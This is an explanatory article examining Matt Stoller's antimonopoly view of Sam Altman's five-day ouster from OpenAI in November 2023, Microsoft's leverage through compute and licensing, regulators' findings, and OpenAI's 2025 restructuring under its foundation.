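# Matt Stoller on the November 2023 firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

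## Matt Stoller and the five days at OpenAI

Matt Stoller is an American writer on monopoly and political power. In 2023 he edited the newsletter BIG and directed research at the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington group that campaigns for tougher enforcement of competition law. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November Altman had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were set to leave. According to an unconfirmed account, Stoller treated those five days as proof that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had far more leverage over the company than its formal rights gave it, and that nonprofit control had failed.

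### A writer on monopoly

Stoller worked in Congress before he wrote about OpenAI. According to his own short biography, he worked in the House of Representatives on the Dodd-Frank Act (the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation), the Federal Reserve and the foreclosure crisis, and was a policy adviser and budget analyst at the Senate Budget Committee. He then became a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank focused on competition policy, and was there when his first book, *Goliath*, came out in 2019.

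Stoller's *Goliath* is a history of American fights over corporate power in the twentieth century. One of its central figures is Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who spent decades attacking big banks and chain stores. National Review (2019) placed the book in a longer history that begins with colonial resentment of the British East India Company's tea monopoly and includes the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust statute. Stoller objects to a change that began in the late 1970s, when American courts and agencies came to judge mergers mainly by their likely effect on consumers, especially on prices, and became unlikely to block a deal that didn't raise them. *Trustbusting is as American as apple pie*, The Ink's interview with Stoller, says in its introduction that he believes intellectuals on the left and the right abandoned an old national tradition in those years, with disastrous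 results. He belongs to what is now called the antimonopoly movement, made up of writers, lawyers and officials who see concentrated corporate power as a political danger, apart from its effect on prices.

He applies this week by week in BIG, whose tagline is "The history and politics of monopoly power". By 2024 it had hundreds of thousands of subscribers, according to RSS Parrot's feed listing, *BIG by Matt Stoller*. A typical issue, *Congress Gets Ready to Smash Big Tech Monopolies*, discusses the report that ended a sixteen-month House investigation of Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon.

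Stoller usually asks who holds power over a market, and how, before he asks what anyone in it intends. A firm can hold that power through ownership, a contract, or a supply that its customers cannot get elsewhere. Most coverage in November 2023 began with the directors' motives, whereas someone using Stoller's approach would begin with OpenAI's unusual organisation chart.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

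A charity was at the top of OpenAI's structure. Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in 2015 with the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people can) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission.

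In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary under the charity because donations could not pay for enough compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Investors in the subsidiary could earn a return only up to a ceiling, which for the first round was 100 times the original stake. Someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. The charity also controlled the company that managed the subsidiary, so the charity's board governed the whole structure and could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

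Microsoft had invested in OpenAI's subsidiary, which gave it no vote in the parent organization. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion but had so far delivered only part of that sum. Investors usually have some say over a company's strategy through governance rights or board seats, but a second Fortune article (2023) explained that OpenAI's investors had none. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, reported that some observers blamed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for letting the company grow dependent on a start-up without securing even one guaranteed board seat.

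Microsoft rejected press reports that it had a 49% stake in OpenAI, a description that suggests ordinary shares. When British regulators began asking questions in December 2023, the company replied that it was not a shareholder and had only a right to part of the profits (Fortune, 2023). So OpenAI's largest backer formally had neither ownership nor a board seat. Those terms don't settle how much power Microsoft had in practice through its cash, its data centres and its access to OpenAI's technology.

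Three directors had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, and the remaining six had not agreed on replacements. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four of the six directors made a majority.

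All of this has changed since 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft took a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune (2025).

### From the firing to the return

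On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman over a video call. They gave one reason in a blog post, preserved in *Archive for November 17, 2023* (mjtsai, 2023): Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered their work but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but announced that he would stay at the company. He resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

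**Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November.** Investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or the company's finances or safety practices, which made it harder for the directors to keep withholding details. Altman went to the San Francisco office on Sunday to negotiate. His side wanted the directors to resign, but the two sides could not agree on who should replace them, and the talks collapsed. That night the board passed over Murati, who had been working for Altman's return, and hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the company's third chief executive in three days.

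Early on Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Reporters disagreed about how firm this was. Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two men now worked for Microsoft. Lima and DiMolfetta noted in *Microsoft’s Altman ‘acquisition’ stokes fear AI control is consolidating* that Nadella, in television interviews that same day, had left open the possibility that they would return to OpenAI. The second account proved more accurate, since neither man ever started the job at Microsoft.

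The offer still mattered because OpenAI's employees could use it. In an open letter, they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever signed three days after voting for the dismissal and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

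Negotiations resumed on Tuesday 21 November, and late that evening in San Francisco (already Wednesday on the east coast) OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Fortune (2023) described this as an initial board that would assemble a larger one, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats. Nadella welcomed the change as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

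Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman gave up their board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. When the new board formally took over at the end of November, Microsoft obtained a non-voting observer seat. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) treats this as the moment when competition authorities began to worry.

### Why the directors did it

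Early guesses about the firing ranged from a secret breakthrough to a revolt by people afraid of AI against people who wanted to sell it. Later accounts are less dramatic and largely agree that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them.

Toner gave the fullest account from inside the board, in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that he considered critical of OpenAI. Testifying in 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors in which he accused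 Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also conceded that much of his material was second-hand, largely from Murati.

The dispute over Toner's seat helps explain the timing. If she had left, five directors would have remained, and with Sutskever's support Altman and Brockman would have had three of the five votes, enough to choose who filled the empty seats. Sutskever instead sided with Altman's opponents, which gave them four of six votes. They could not count on keeping that majority, and they lost Sutskever's support within three days.

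The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary in which it attributed the firing to a loss of trust, and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. No full report followed. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger thezvi discusses a long later account of Altman's conduct, based on interviews with current and former employees. According to that account, Summers and Taylor limited the inquiry to narrow questions of possible criminality. The blogger calls the inquiry "mostly fake". Altman told the interviewers he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but one of their unnamed sources called this a lie. The summary is therefore weak evidence that Altman behaved well, but it is better evidence of why he was fired, because the people who fired him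 also say that trust was the issue.

### What Stoller said, and when

No newsletter issue, post or interview from 17 November to the end of December 2023 has been found in which Stoller discusses the firing. This does not establish that he kept quiet, and he may well have said something that week, since he writes about Microsoft for a living.

The existing material dates from before and after this gap. On 7 June 2023, five months before the crisis, the American Economic Liberties Project listed a Washington Post article on the cost of building AI. Stoller had spoken to the paper for the article about how a race fuelled by subsidies might consolidate the industry. He was already treating AI as a question of market power when most of the public argument was about what the models could do.

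The American Economic Liberties Project's list of press items for 5 to 11 December 2023 covers airline mergers, drug prices and the federal merger guidelines, but not OpenAI. That month the group, which employs Stoller, signed a joint letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023) that urged the Biden administration to act against large technology companies. The signatories called "efforts to control AI companies through minority stakes" a danger to competition. This is close to the view at issue, but it is a coalition's position, and Stoller did not sign the letter in his own name.

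His first dated statement after the crisis comes from 25 January 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, had just ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024), Stoller welcomed the study and described the partnerships as "big quasi-mergers", deals that may have the effect of a takeover without formally being one. His three-sentence comment covers the whole industry and doesn't mention Altman, the board or nonprofits. Four days later the American Economic Liberties Project noted that the New York Times newsletter DealBook had quoted him on Microsoft, but the subject was layoffs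 at Activision Blizzard, the video game company that Microsoft had bought the previous autumn.

Stoller's own words therefore give some indirect support to the part of the supposed reading that concerns Microsoft, but none to the part about nonprofit governance. Other people did make the Microsoft argument during the crisis. On 20 November, Lima and DiMolfetta gathered reactions from critics of the big technology companies, but did not quote Stoller. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made the boldest claim in their article, that Microsoft was carrying out "a de facto acquisition" of OpenAI by hiring its staff.

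## Did Microsoft control OpenAI without owning it?

Stoller came closest to this question in an email interview that Politico published on 15 December 2023, about three weeks after Altman's return and six weeks before Stoller's comment on quasi-mergers. In *5 questions for Matt Stoller* (Robertson, 2023), he called AI "a business method, not a product" and compared it to the wheel. He did not mention the firing, but he said that anyone who wants to understand how companies build large language models should look at Nvidia's market power or at competition in cloud computing.

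Stoller's one remark about OpenAI fits poorly with the reading attributed to him. He described it as "a much smaller firm" that had released the kind of AI that Google invented and left unused, and he offered this as an example of what small companies do when no monopolist restrains them. This makes OpenAI sound independent, which is consistent with the attributed reading only if a firm can be free to invent while depending on one supplier for the means to do it. His advice to study cloud computing suggests roughly that.

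The argument is that no board decision that Microsoft opposed could last, because OpenAI could not operate without the compute and money Microsoft was providing, whereas Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI. Microsoft held a licence to the technology and could hire the people who made it. The argument also assumes that Microsoft would use its position and that the directors cared whether the company survived.

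### Where the leverage came from

The best public account of the contracts comes from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which obtained internal documents from both companies. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute in 2023 for research, its own products and the API, the service through which other companies build on its models. OpenAI had also agreed to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would build for it. Training and running large models takes large numbers of specialised chips networked together, so OpenAI could not have moved to another supplier over a weekend even if its contract had allowed it. The CMA concluded that this dependence gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI, though it blacked out most of its examples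 for commercial confidentiality.

Microsoft's investment gave it leverage over OpenAI mainly because much of the money had yet to arrive, and an investor has little leverage through money the company has already spent. Some of the outstanding money was due as credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, pointed out during the crisis. Using this leverage openly would have meant a fight over the contract, and Nadella took a softer line in public. Fortune reported on 20 November that he planned to stay in business with OpenAI but would push for changes to its board structure.

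The licence made OpenAI less necessary to Microsoft. In Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, Thompson described it as perpetual and as covering source code and model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work), with an exception for artificial general intelligence. Microsoft could therefore keep using the existing models whatever happened to OpenAI, which weakened the directors' last resort of closing the company. According to the employees' open letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

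Nadella made much the same point to the journalist Kara Swisher during the crisis. If OpenAI disappeared, he said, Microsoft would still have the people, the compute, the data and the rights: "We are below them, above them, around them." In the interview, this was closer to reassurance for customers who had built on OpenAI's models and wondered what would happen to them. Elon Musk's lawyers have since quoted the phrase in Musk v. Altman, his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose, where it sounds like a boast of control. Nadella's claim that Microsoft could survive without OpenAI supports the second step of the argument, but it doesn't show that Microsoft had the power to choose OpenAI's chief executive.

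Microsoft also had some influence over OpenAI's choice of business partners. The CMA found that in the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product on the API by itself. But Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make its own deal with Apple.

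Microsoft had meanwhile given up the most obvious form of power over OpenAI, a seat on the nonprofit's board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement no longer included that right. Critics who blamed Nadella for failing to obtain a seat missed the odder fact that Microsoft had once been entitled to one. A seat would have given regulators another reason to look for control, but no public document explains Microsoft's choice.

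### A takeover with no purchase

British merger law has terms for power that falls short of ownership. A firm has *material influence* if it can affect another company's policy, for instance by vetoing some proposals. It has *de facto control* if it can determine that policy in practice, without a majority of the shares or board seats. Policy here means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategy. Moving from influence to control can count as a merger even if nobody buys a share.

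Two commentators saw Nadella's job offer as a takeover of OpenAI. Thompson wrote that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0 and zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit". Steven Weber called the same plan a "de facto acquisition".

Thompson's point about antitrust depends on what merger law covers. The main American statute, section 7 of the Clayton Act, applies to acquisitions of shares or assets, and employees are neither. They can resign when they like, and California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce contracts that bar them from joining a competitor. If several hundred people resign and take jobs at the same company, there is no seller or purchase price, and there may be nothing to report to the authorities. Microsoft already had a licence to the software, so it would not have needed to buy that either. Still, "zero risk" was too confident. In March 2024 Microsoft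 hired most of the staff of another start-up, Inflection AI, and licensed its models. The CMA decided that it could review this as a merger, then cleared it because it did not expect serious harm to competition.

By the night of 21 November the hiring plan was moot, and so were the claims Thompson and Weber had based on it. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* makes an argument that does not depend on the plan. It says Microsoft "did not need to own OpenAI in order to control it", because exclusive contracts and the supply of compute already gave it control. The article compares OpenAI to the delivery firms that work only for Amazon, which sets their routes and rates but avoids responsibility for their accidents and their unionising drivers. Large companies can work this way, according to the article, because American courts in the 1970s relaxed the rules on restrictive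 contracts between firms at different levels of a supply chain. On this view Microsoft probably never meant to absorb OpenAI's staff, since ownership would have brought it liability and little extra power.

This is the closest published match to what Stoller meant two months later by "quasi-mergers", and it explains why the lack of a Microsoft director on OpenAI's board is weak evidence against Microsoft's control. But the comparison with Amazon does not fit Altman's firing, the event that prompted it. OpenAI's directors dismissed the person on whom Microsoft's AI strategy depended and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice, whereas a delivery contractor that treated Amazon that way would expect to lose its contract.

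Microsoft was also more exposed than Amazon would be. Although Thompson talked of a free acquisition, he stressed that Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into Windows, Office and many lesser products, was building data centres to suit OpenAI, and had just released a chip tuned to run its models. Cutting off OpenAI's compute would have damaged a partner Microsoft relied on. The licence limited that damage, but the old models would have lost value quickly without the people who improve them.

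### Which pressures broke the board

The order of events gives a rough test of Microsoft's control. Throughout the weekend, Microsoft had its compute contract, its licence and billions of dollars it had pledged but not yet paid. The board still refused to reinstate Altman, even though other investors and senior staff were also pressing for his return. It gave in only after Nadella offered jobs at Microsoft and employees threatened to take them.

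If Microsoft had made no offer, OpenAI's employees would still have been angry, and other companies wanted them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. But a researcher who went to Salesforce would have left behind the team, the code and the supercomputers. Microsoft could hire everyone together and, because of its licence, let them continue much the same work. On Tuesday morning its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay too. Without Microsoft's offer, the employees could only have threatened in their letter to scatter to different companies, which is harder to organise and easier for a board to doubt. The directors would probably have held out longer, and might have obtained better terms. The CMA, which had the internal documents, reached a similar conclusion, that Altman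 "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support.

Microsoft's computing power and its licence to OpenAI's technology mattered that week mainly because they made its job offer believable. A company without them could have promised little more than salaries.

The employees had their own financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let employees cash out part of their stakes. A mass departure would have wrecked the sale. Scott's promise protected their pay, but if the staff left, their stakes would no longer be worth what Thrive had been ready to pay. This helps explain why the employees asked first for Altman's return in their letter and kept a move to Microsoft as a fallback.

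Some employees would surely have signed the threat to resign even without the share sale. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, saw the threat as evidence of a "cultish and borderline messianic employee culture". *Altman, Musk, and concentrated power in tech* (Robertson, 2023) reports that he cited social media reports that Altman had personally interviewed every new hire. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whose reporting thezvi quotes, write that Altman went home on the day of the firing and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Loyalty, money and pressure from colleagues all gave employees reasons to sign, so nobody can say how many signatures each produced. Had loyalty been the only motive, the board might have faced losing a few dozen people instead of nearly all of them, and could perhaps have survived that.

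Without the employees' threat to leave, Microsoft's offer would have covered only Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had already left OpenAI. The board had in effect accepted that loss when it appointed Emmett Shear as interim CEO.

So the objection that the staff decided the outcome has considerable merit. The CMA found that OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the letter, and that Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the directors after the firing. Microsoft heard about the proposed new board through Altman, and its part in choosing that board was not decisive. Nor did it get everything it wanted afterwards. A week after Altman's return, Meyer (2023) passed on reports that neither Microsoft nor the other investors would have a seat on the enlarged board. The chapter on *Artificial Intelligence* in *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, credits both a "powerful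 investor-supplier" and "an irreplaceable labor force" with restoring Altman.

That division seems right, and it means the third step of the argument claims too much. The board could not resist Microsoft and almost the whole staff at once. It is harder to tell from that weekend whether the board could have resisted Microsoft alone, because pressure through compute and funding works over months, and the board that fired Altman lasted only days.

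### What the regulators found

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023 because Microsoft's apparent part in Altman's return suggested that it might have moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control. It found that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the November events and had a high level of material influence over OpenAI. OpenAI had found new investors and new sources of compute, sometimes against Microsoft's interests, and the CMA did not think a controlled company could have done so.

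The finding carries weight because at that early stage the CMA needed only to believe that Microsoft might have gained control. It is less conclusive about 2023, because the legal question was whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at the time of the decision. The CMA relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's data centres. Critics also distrusted the timing, because the British government had appointed a former head of Amazon's UK business as the CMA's interim chair a few weeks earlier. The passages on November 2023 are harder to dismiss as political, since they rest on details such as who spoke to whom.

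OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. Later in the inquiry, in September 2024, it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. Both accounts served OpenAI's interests, since it was defending its independence in 2023 and wanted looser terms by late 2024. Microsoft admitted to having had material influence since 2019.

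That admission had no consequences for Microsoft. In 2019 the CMA had seen no reason to investigate, because OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain, and by the time OpenAI became important, the deadline for reviewing the original deal had passed. This supports Stoller's complaint about quasi-mergers better than Altman's firing and return do. A large company can gain influence over a small one before regulators take notice, and by then it may be too late for them to review the deal.

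Other European authorities also declined to treat the partnership as a merger. Groza (2025), in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*, notes that Germany's competition authority closed its case in late 2023 and that the European Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. She thinks merger law was a sensible place to start but the wrong main tool, because antitrust law has no good way to deal with collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels.

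The American inquiry that Stoller had welcomed was broader. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI alongside Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, another AI developer. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. In the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), the staff described rights to consultation, control and exclusivity that the cloud companies had gained through their investments. In passages that Groza quotes, they warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing resources and give the partners sensitive technical and business information.

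Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report on 17 January 2025 (Ferguson, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). President Trump made Ferguson chairman three days later. That summer, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (Troutman, *Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). Stoller's side got an official description of the kind of power he was worried about, but no ruling that Microsoft controlled OpenAI and no action to reduce that power.

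### A hold that loosened

Most of the loosening came through negotiation. In June 2024 Microsoft allowed OpenAI to use extra capacity from Oracle, and in July it gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new compute for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI get elsewhere whatever Microsoft chose not to provide, although the API stayed exclusive to Microsoft. Groza adds OpenAI's $12 billion deal in March 2025 with CoreWeave, a cloud company whose biggest customer was Microsoft. The deal gave OpenAI a stake in one of Microsoft's suppliers. Nolan (2025) judges in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that the October 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with long-term gains.

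Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their deal again in April 2026, and OpenAI became free to sell its models through other clouds. According to The Daily Brief (2026), a small news site, Microsoft could accept this because it no longer relied on OpenAI alone for the most advanced models. In Musk v. Altman, Musk describes OpenAI as a profit-seeking company under Microsoft's control. The new terms let OpenAI argue more credibly that it is not a "Microsoft subsidiary in disguise".

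The later loosening of the partnership doesn't refute the claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI spent the next two and a half years finding other suppliers and investors, as a company would if it had learned how much it depended on one partner. Microsoft also had to agree to many of the changes, which implies that until then it could have refused them. The loosening does count against the stronger reading that Microsoft had in effect bought OpenAI, because an owner keeps its power until it decides to sell. Microsoft's power came from scarce chips, promised money and a contract, and it shrank once other companies could offer OpenAI chips and money.

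## The nonprofit board's failure and who should control AI companies

The charity that controlled OpenAI lost its fight over Altman's firing in five days, while Microsoft's hold on the company loosened over two and a half years. An unconfirmed account credits Stoller with an argument about the charity's defeat, but that argument comes from other people's work. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that power was effective only while staff and funders stayed. On this argument, a charity cannot restrain a company that depends on outside capital, so public law has to.

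Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Tech Policy Press that "for-profit forces defeated the nonprofit forces" in a fight inside OpenAI. By for-profit forces he meant both Microsoft and the employees, who were hoping to cash in their stock.

### A dismissal that did not last

Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023) recall in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that he presented OpenAI's structure on his world tour that year as a firebreak against reckless development. After his return, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about risks to human survival, told them, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The board did have the power to fire him and used it, but the directors reversed the decision themselves because keeping to it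 would have left them in charge of an almost empty company.

Toner told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview reposted in *Is OpenAI Imploding?*, that a lawyer for OpenAI had said the directors might breach their fiduciary duties (their legal obligations to the organisation) if the company fell apart, and so had to resign at once. She replied that the nonprofit's mission came first. Her argument was better, since a charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, and OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to think of their money as a donation. But the right to let the company collapse was useful only if a collapse would serve the mission. In November 2023, a collapse would probably have led the same researchers to build much the same models at Microsoft, without a charity overseeing them.

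### The directors' mistakes

Perhaps the structure was sound and these directors used it badly. They kept the contents of Sutskever's memo from the staff and appointed Murati without securing her support. Sutskever also misjudged the employees, despite having worked with them for years. He testified in 2025 that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

Toner defended the secrecy in her 2024 interview, saying the directors were sure Altman would do all he could to undermine them if he learned of their plan. That explains why they told nobody beforehand, but not why they stayed almost silent the following weekend, when Altman knew everything and his side was talking to reporters. Legal advice and a wish to protect the people who had complained may partly explain that silence.

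A better-prepared board would have kept some of the staff, but it would still have faced Microsoft's job offers and employees with a share sale at stake. The directors' conduct therefore probably does more to explain how quickly and completely they lost than why they lost. They did get Altman and Brockman off the board, but Altman rejoined it in March 2024, less than four months later, when WilmerHale's inquiry ended.

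The Harvard Law Review's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* goes further and takes the reinstatement as a sign that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially from its initial commitments". The inference is shaky, because the directors fired Altman over doubts about his honesty, not the mission. The episode does suggest that a board that noticed such a drift would have had trouble correcting it.

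### Charities that do control companies

A charity can restrain a company with outside investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark owns a little over a quarter of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but holds about three quarters of the votes. In October 2025 it clashed with the company's board over how fast to replace directors. The chairman and six independent directors left, and the foundation's chairman took over as company chairman. Unlike OpenAI's employees after Altman's firing, the company's scientists did not threaten to leave.

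Novo Nordisk, however, funds itself from drug sales, and much of its value is in patents and factories. OpenAI in 2023 needed billions of dollars in new funding every year or two, and much of its value was in a few hundred employees who could resign. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, that a charity will struggle to restrain a company that has to keep raising money and whose staff can take its most valuable knowledge elsewhere.

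OpenAI's later conduct fits this narrower claim. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2025), the board that followed the crisis announced that the mission would require far more capital. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round but could cut it by as much as half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The AI newsletter Obsolete obtained a letter that OpenAI's lawyers sent to California's attorney general that May, and concluded that the company most feared anything that might slow its fundraising. It added that investors had reportedly balked at nonprofit control.

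### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI first proposed in December 2024 that the charity give up control in exchange for shares. Critics organised against the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's founders had set it up to solve the problem of profit-driven development, and quoted a message proposing that the technology belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control. It completed a different restructuring in October, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

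The OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, in the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. Common Dreams, citing the New York Times, reported that Altman had no significant stake. These percentages have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI has sold more shares.

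The foundation has a special right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. The directors choose the chief executive, so the foundation could still get rid of Altman, if necessary by replacing directors who refused to dismiss him.

In practice, the foundation shares all but one board member with the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, and Altman sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. A foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would usually be opposing a board he also sits on. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), written when OpenAI announced the outline of the deal, said a repeat of November 2023 was possible in theory but "extremely unlikely", because the nonprofit's board was now much more tightly under Altman's control. Olson (2026),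 in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, also saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal, but thought the directors might restrain Altman's spending because they were pressing the company harder for investor returns. The founders had intended a different kind of oversight.

Weissman called the foundation's control empty. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a nonprofit coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked the Chronicle whether the organization was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Despite its name, the organization is not legally a private foundation, so it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

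The attorneys general did obtain some protection. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. On other matters, they must also weigh shareholders' interests, and Delaware law lets only shareholders with a sizeable holding, not members of the public, sue over how the directors balance the two.

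OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general because a charity controlled it and the law protects charitable assets. An ordinary start-up could have rewritten its purpose without asking any official. The charitable structure worked badly as a way for directors to discipline a chief executive, but it let public officials intervene, which complicates the argument for replacing charitable control with public law.

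The charity gave up a lot of potential money when OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps totaled about $272 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received roughly $728 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion from its 26% stake under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out only $200 billion, the charity might have received little under the old terms and would now receive $52 billion. The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse if it does as well as its founders predicted.

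### What public rules could do

Stoller's recorded remedies for AI go little further than support for the Federal Trade Commission's study. Others in his movement were more specific. Two days before the firing, Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) argued that a handful of large companies had already positioned themselves to control AI, and that rigorous competition policy would make it benefit the public. Courtney Radsch, who works at the institute, applied this argument to OpenAI in *The real story of the OpenAI debacle is the tyranny of big tech*, and wanted the episode to force people to confront "the dangers of monopoly capitalism". Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI auditing, argued more broadly in The Information that December that companies can't police themselves, and that the governments and nonprofits that might police them need help.

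The most complete set of proposals with any link to Stoller comes from two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). They argue that rules set in advance are likely to work better than antitrust suits brought after the damage is done. They would borrow from the law of railways, telephone networks and utilities, and add industrial policy, cooperative governance and public options (services provided by the government). A draft they circulated in October 2023 already thanked Stoller for helpful conversations, though this does not show that he agrees with their conclusions.

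One tool from that body of law is structural separation, which bars a company that runs essential infrastructure from owning businesses that depend on it. Congress applied it to railways in 1906 by barring them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines had an incentive to overcharge other mines. Applied to AI, the rule would keep Microsoft, Amazon and Google from holding stakes in developers that rent their data centres. The government would not have to prove in each case that an investment amounted to control, the point at which merger review of the OpenAI partnership stopped.

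Separation would also cut developers off from their richest backers. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, stresses in Bloomberg Law's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* that the technology giants have a reason to keep AI from disrupting their existing businesses. He compares this to Microsoft's campaign in the 1990s against Netscape, whose web browser threatened Windows. But an independent developer still needs tens of billions of dollars, and without public money or deep private markets, a ban on investment by cloud companies might leave fewer developers. Vivek Ghosal, an economist writing in ProMarket, finds the industry fairly competitive, with partnerships shifting all the time, and sees no case for investigating the investments.

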